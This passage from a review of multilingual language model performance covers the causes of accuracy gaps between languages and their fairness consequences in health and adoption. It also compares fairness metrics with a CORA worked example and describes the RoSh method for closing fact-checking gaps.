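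These laws show that other languages count as extra text, so the amount of text and the presence of related languages are partly the same explanation. They also imply that the text a model needs grows more slowly than the number of languages it covers. In the *ATLAS* estimate, a model that covers four times as many languages needs 2.74 times the total text and 1.4 times the size to keep its quality, so each language needs about a third less text. But *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that adding related languages can help a small language and hurt a large one.

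These findings all concern predicting text, and they don't necessarily show that facts transfer between languages. Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than a model trained on either half alone, but it shared hardly any of the invented facts between the two languages. Training on a well-covered related language may therefore improve a model's Norwegian grammar and vocabulary without helping it recall in Norwegian what it learned from Swedish text, unless the names look the same in both languages.

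### Errors of translation and scoring

Faults in the tests could also produce a gap. Native speakers found that such faults accounted for a large share of CORA's Japanese errors, and MKQA's own checks found more bad answers in Chinese than in English. Da Silva and Eicher removed the main scoring problem by using only English answers with the same accepted wording, but a gap of 7.8 points remained. They also had crowd workers compare pairs of answers that one model gave after reading the same article in two languages. The workers preferred the answer from the language with more resources in 85 of 138 clear decisions, so the difference appears in human judgments as well as in word-matching scores.

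Translation is harder to rule out as a cause, because the English articles were the originals and anything lost or changed in translation would lower the other languages' scores. The pair repeated the test with three of the models on FLORES-200, a separate set of translated texts. The languages ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of about 0.79), which makes it less likely that a few poor translations of the religious articles caused the result. Scoring and translation errors explain part of the gap on MKQA, particularly for names in other scripts, but they don't explain why models read Fon so badly.

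### What the evidence can separate, and an experiment for the rest

Researchers can test whether a model failed to find the right passage or failed to read it by supplying the passage, and whether it failed to read the passage or failed to write the answer by asking for answers in English. They can also separate the effect of how many tokens a language has from the effect of how many it shares with English. But they can't yet separate the effects of script, amount of text and relatedness to English in any model that people use, because these factors overlap. In MKQA, the well-covered relatives of English mostly use the Latin alphabet, while Khmer has a different script, little text and no close relation to English.

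On MKQA, Finnish scored higher than Russian under both Command-R and LcRL, although it isn't related to English and has far less text online than Russian. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, which seems to matter more on this benchmark than the amount of text or relatedness to English. The comparison doesn't show whether the model recalls more facts in Finnish or only gets credit for names spelled the same in Finnish and English.

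*DEPART* (2026) enters script, language family and several measures of distance from English together in a regression, with scripts in seven groups and families in eight. But almost no language except Korean uses the Korean alphabet, and almost none except Thai uses the Thai script, so it is hard to separate the effect of either script from the effect of the language itself.

An experiment could vary script, amount of text and related languages independently. Serbian would suit it well, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and a program can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. Researchers would pretrain small models on a fixed amount of English plus a small, medium or large amount of Serbian, in one alphabet or the other, with or without text in a close relative such as Bulgarian, converted to the same alphabet. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 mixtures. They would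 put invented facts into the English text only, as Gaber and colleagues did, and then fine-tune two copies of each model on question answering, one with Serbian questions and one without.

Each explanation predicts a different result. If the amount of text matters, recall of the invented facts in Serbian should rise with the amount of Serbian text and hardly depend on the alphabet. If script matters, the models trained on Latin letters should recall more at every amount of Serbian text. If related languages matter, Bulgarian should help most where Serbian text is scarce. If the gap comes from leaving Serbian out of fine-tuning, the models fine-tuned with Serbian should do better in all 12 mixtures. Asking each question once with answer options and once without would show how much of the loss comes from spelling.

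Three repetitions of each mixture would take 36 pretraining runs, about as many as the 39 in von Rad and colleagues' study. The result would hold only for small models and one language, and Serbian is a distant relative of English, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with a language such as Turkish or Korean. Developers of large models could run a narrower version at little cost by leaving one language out of fine-tuning and publishing the scores in that language with and without it.

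## What the gaps mean for fairness between language users

Whatever causes the gap, it harms people who ask in a badly served language. Some get a wrong answer that reads well. Others switch to English if they can, or don't use the tool at all. There is evidence for all three effects, though it is weaker for the last two because countries differ in many other ways. How to measure fairness is a separate problem, and which system is fairer can depend on which of the usual measures is used.

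### Wrong answers in fluent prose

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the same 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Another model graded the answers using an answer sheet. Average accuracy was 78.5% in English, 65.5% in Kazakh and 62.7% in Mongolian, and fluency was 100%, 89.0% and 87.5%, respectively.

Beibitkhan concludes from a small test run by one person that models stay fluent while they lose accuracy. The averages hardly show this for Kazakh, where fluency and accuracy fell by similar amounts, but one model distorts them. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh and earned only 4.7% of the available points in Mongolian. The totals imply that the other seven models averaged at least 98% for fluency in Mongolian but only 70% to 72% for accuracy. A Mongolian speaker who can't check an answer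 elsewhere therefore gets little warning when it is wrong.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model scored the answers and might have been biased toward English, so the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the difference came from their content.

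### Health answers

Errors matter more when the question is medical. *HealMed* (2026) tests models on 1,000 medical questions in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The table shows how much accuracy 14 models lost on average when choosing among fixed answers, and how often ten models scored below 3 out of 5 when writing their own.

| Language | Accuracy lost compared with English, in points | Written answers scoring below 3 |
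|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 59.7% |

The judge, again a language model, found problems with medical terms in half of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones. It gave low safety scores to 16.6% of the Swahili answers and 22.5% of the Zulu ones.

These averages mostly describe open models and models specialised in medicine. The five commercial models were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in the three languages with fewer resources (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the other six, and GPT-5.4's written answers were equally good in both groups. Among open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B had about the same overall accuracy (65%), but the gap was 9.7 points for Gemma and 26.8 for Qwen. A clinic that picked Qwen for its average would serve Zulu speakers much worse than one that picked Gemma.

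The commercial models' gaps may be partly an effect of translation. When experts corrected the machine translations, accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu rose or fell by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points, about the size of the commercial models' gaps. Translation errors don't cast the same doubt on the open models' losses in Zulu. People who can't pay for the best models face the largest gaps, and models that charge by the token cost more to use in languages such as Amharic.

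*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that models diagnose and reason worse in a language other than English, across medical specialties, and warns that this could widen existing differences in health. That is plausible, but a benchmark can't measure how many patients act on a chatbot's advice or what happens to them.

### Switching to English or not using AI

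Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally higher than the share of the population who know it, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally lower.

People also used models more in languages where the models performed better. Most languages in which models scored below about 65% on a translated exam appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. African languages, which averaged 41.3%, were almost absent.

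People may have switched to English because the answers in their own language were bad, but early users were probably better educated than their neighbours and so more likely to know English. The data can't separate these explanations, and models have improved since. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork was the main use in most countries, especially poor ones, so many of the people affected were probably students.

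Some people may not use AI at all because of their language. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared 147 countries using Microsoft's estimates of AI use. In countries whose main language has little text online, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 points. The researchers call this a shortfall of about 20%, measured against actual use. Measured against the 12.1% they would expect without the language disadvantage, it is 17%.

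The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods gave intervals that just include zero. The study also assigned each country a single language. Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as well served, presumably because of French, although many people there speak it poorly or not at all. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, and other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates. The study found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

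### Four ways to score fairness

Developers often have to choose between two models that are each better in some languages. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, point out that researchers usually pick the model with the higher average score across languages and seldom explain why. In that average, a gain in German offsets an equal loss in Khmer.

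One alternative to ranking models by average accuracy is to require equal accuracy in all languages. Another, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that society should give priority to the worst off, is to choose the model with the highest score in its worst language. This second rule can favour a model with a lower average. On TyDi QA, it favours MMTE, which averaged 58.1 and never fell below 49.9, over XLM-R, which averaged 65.1 but scored only 31.9 in its worst language.

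Choudhury and Deshpande prefer Rawls's rule, and part of their argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about the total benefit. That person would weight each language by how much it matters:

total benefit = Σ weight × accuracy

The weights add up to 1, but nobody knows the right ones, and they change over time. The weighted total can never be lower than the accuracy in the worst language, and it equals that accuracy if all the weight falls there. Raising the lowest score therefore gives the best guarantee whatever the weights are. This is a cautious choice, and someone with a rough idea of the weights could reasonably choose differently.

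The obvious weights are numbers of speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put these weights and equal weights into one formula:

demand for a language = (its speakers)^τ / Σ (speakers of each language)^τ

global score = Σ demand × utility

Utility is the system's performance as a share of the best possible. With τ = 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers, and with τ = 0 every language counts equally. By MKQA's figures, Mandarin has 69 times as many speakers as Khmer, so it counts 69 times as much at τ = 1 and about eight times as much at τ = 0.5.

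The choice of τ determines which languages should get attention first. At τ = 1, these are large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, most of which are already well served. At intermediate values, they include Amharic, Bengali, Thai and Yoruba. Close to τ = 0, they are the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

### A worked example with CORA

Longpre and colleagues list the share of the world's people who speak each MKQA language, as a first or second language. With CORA's scores, these shares give a speaker-weighted average:

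weighted average = Σ (share × score) / Σ share

The calculation uses the mean of the Simplified and Traditional Chinese scores (5.3) for Mandarin and the Hong Kong score for Cantonese. Without English, the products of score and share add up to 949.5 and the shares to 50.73, which gives a weighted average of 18.7. The plain average over the 25 non-English versions is 21.1. The table compares CORA with the translation pipeline.

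| Measure | CORA | Translation pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average without English | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| Speaker-weighted average without English | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Plain average with English | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Speaker-weighted average with English | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| English score minus the plain average of the others | 19.5 | 27.2 |
| Lowest score | 5.2 (Simplified Chinese) | 1.2 (Khmer) |

CORA does better than the pipeline on every measure, although the pipeline would serve English and Arabic speakers better. Weighting CORA's average by number of speakers, rather than counting each language equally, lowers it if English is left out and raises it if English is included.

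Mandarin causes most of the drop. Its speakers make up 14.54% of the world's people, and the scoring program probably made its score too low. If Mandarin had scored 13, as Simplified Chinese did in the 2022 competition, the weighted average would be 20.9. The shares also count many people more than once, such as Dutch speakers who know English, so the weighted average isn't quite an average over people.

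A speaker-weighted average can hide large changes in languages with fewer speakers, while a plain average ignores how many people speak each language. If a developer raised Khmer from 5.8 to 40.6, CORA's English score, the system would go from nearly useless to the best available for Khmer speakers. The plain average without English would rise by 1.4 points, but the speaker-weighted average would rise by only 0.14, as much as it would from a half-point gain in Mandarin.

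The lowest score comes from a single language, so a fault in that language's test can determine it. Here, a developer guided by the lowest score would focus on Simplified Chinese, one of the best-resourced languages. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend checking such outliers before applying any rule.

The gap between English and the other languages doesn't show how good a system is, and neither does the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when all languages score the same and close to 1 when only one has any support. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks language technology across languages, uses it alongside the measures of Blasi and colleagues, and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) reports a 12.9% reduction in it. CORA's is 0.25 and the pipeline's is 0.32, but both coefficients would stay the same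 if every score were cut in half.

### The questions that each community asks

All these figures come from questions that began as English searches. That makes scores comparable across languages, but a system that answers Arabic speakers' own questions well may serve them better than its MKQA score suggests. Asai and colleagues tested CORA on both kinds of question.

| Language | MKQA (translated from English) | XOR-TyDi QA (native speakers' questions) |
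|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 26.8 | 42.2 |
| Russian | 19.8 | 45.9 |
| Japanese | 19.7 | 44.5 |
| Arabic | 12.8 | 59.8 |
| Korean | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Telugu | not included | 44.7 |
| Bengali | not included | 40.4 |

Arabic ranks fourth of the five shared languages on MKQA but first on the native questions in the second column, while Finnish drops from first to fourth. Neither ranking is definitive, because CORA had trained on questions like the native ones, and their difficulty varies between languages. But anyone who used MKQA to decide which speakers needed help would give Arabic much higher priority than Finnish, and the native questions suggest otherwise.

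### Who is missing from MKQA

MKQA does not include Bengali, Telugu, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic. Hindi alone has hundreds of millions of speakers. An MKQA average, however it is weighted, does not measure how well a system answers questions in these languages.

Longpre and colleagues calculate that 90.62% of the world's population lives in a country where one of MKQA's languages is official. That counts everyone in India and Nigeria as covered, because English is an official language in both, but by their figures only about a sixth of the world's people speak English, including second-language speakers.

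*GlobalBench* scores missing languages as zero. If we do the same with CORA's MKQA scores, the formula of Blasi and colleagues gives at most about 0.16 with τ = 1 and less than 0.001 with τ = 0, out of a possible 1. The second score is so low because the formula covers about 6,500 languages and MKQA only about 25. Zero is too low for an untested language, since CORA clearly could answer some questions in Bengali, for example. But leaving the language out of the average amounts to assuming that CORA does as well in it as in the tested languages, which is usually too generous.

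MKQA's omissions are part of a wider pattern. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models listed for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Among languages with over a million speakers, those with far fewer models than their size would predict are mostly spoken in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts measure developers' effort, not the quality of the models' answers.

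Occhini and colleagues cite official commitments about languages in general. The UN's declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples recognises their right to use their languages, pass them on and be educated in them, and the UN has made 2022 to 2032 the Decade of Indigenous Languages. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, says that 40% of the world's people lack access to education in a language they speak or understand. None of this sets a standard for how accurate an AI system should be in each language, so a government could support the declaration without having any view on whether a chatbot must answer as well in Quechua as in Spanish.

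### Is equal accuracy the right goal?

A developer can close a gap by lowering the best scores. DELTA, the method of Park, Kim and colleagues, nearly evened out the scores across languages but lowered the English one. The other languages gained far more than English lost, so many people would accept that trade. A system that only lowered the English score would also look fairer on a measure of the gap, without helping anyone. Choudhury and Deshpande argue that insisting on equal accuracy can lead a developer to pick a model that is worse overall, particularly when some languages have much less training data. They treat equal accuracy as a long-term goal and recommend raising the lowest score in the meantime.

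They also describe a view on which a gap's fairness depends on its cause. A higher score in Japanese than in Khmer might be acceptable if people have put more work into Japanese data. An advantage from resembling English would be luck, which the system should not pass on to users. CORA did better in Norwegian than in Turkish without training data in either, so on this view much of that difference would be unfair. Applying the view would require knowing how much of each gap comes from resemblance to English, which nobody can yet measure in a full-size model. The view also seems hard on Khmer speakers, who did not choose how much data other people would collect.

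One could also argue that equal accuracy in each language matters less if translation through English works well enough, as it often does for common facts and strong models. But the benefit depended on the model when Beibitkhan had models translate Kazakh or Mongolian questions into English, answer them and translate the answers back. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while the five models trained mainly on English lost about one point. Those five didn't need translation, since they already scored 87% to 88% when asked directly, against 92% in English. Translation was not enough for Aya Expanse, which still scored only 20.0% in Kazakh.

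The case for translating questions into English is weakest for local knowledge. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the strongest models did better on such questions in the original language than in English. Someone asking about a regional dish or a local speed limit may care little whether models are equally accurate across languages on American television trivia. That is a good reason to test the questions each community asks. Equal accuracy still matters on shared questions, because a Swahili speaker who asks about the dose of a common drug needs the same answer as an English speaker.

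### Closing the gap in fact-checking

In *Fair Fact-Checking* (September 2026), Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues tried to raise the lower scores without changing the English ones. They gave eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 1,500 claims in eight languages and had each model judge whether a claim was true. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other seven languages. Llama 3B scored 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing.

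To find out whether the models lacked the facts, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each model as it read a claim. The probe reached 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. The models therefore held much more information about the truth of non-English claims than they used in their verdicts. The researchers estimated that a little over half of the gap came from weaker information inside the model and the rest from a failure to use it.

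Their method, RoSh, corrects the second problem. It takes the list of numbers h that represents a claim in language L at a given layer, and shifts and rotates it to match the English pattern:

new h = (h − average for L) × R + average for English

The researchers calculate the rotation R from 750 claims that exist in both languages. In their illustration, the model reads only the first coordinate of each claim, which is 2 for true English claims and −2 for false ones. True and false Arabic claims differ only in the second coordinate, so the model can't tell them apart. Subtracting the Arabic average of (5, 5) moves a true Arabic claim from (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and a quarter turn then takes it to (2, 1), the position of its English version. The English average is zero in this example, so it doesn't need to be added.

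On the 750 claims kept for testing, the non-English average rose from 0.823 to 0.859 and the gap with English fell from 0.046 to 0.011. Llama 3B's Arabic score rose to 0.841. Of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they got 12.3% wrong in translation, down from 15.7%. English scores didn't change because the system leaves English claims alone.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the RoSh correction closed 75% of the gap, averaged over the eight models, which is probably too high. For DeepSeek 67B, they give a non-English average of 0.861 before the correction, but the scores they list for its seven languages average 0.830. Based on the listed scores, the correction closed 22% of that model's gap instead of 80%, and the average over the eight models falls to about 68%. DeepSeek's Arabic score rose only from 0.642 to 0.658, so an Arabic speaker would have noticed little improvement.

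RoSh helped most in the two smallest models, which had gaps of 0.116 and 0.130. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B were within 0.014 of English before any correction. All eight languages have plenty of text online, and the models gave one-word verdicts rather than written answers. RoSh also needs the same claims in both languages and access to the model's internals, so people who use a closed chatbot could benefit only if its developer applied it. For a language like Fon, in which models seem to understand almost nothing, there may be little hidden knowledge to recover.
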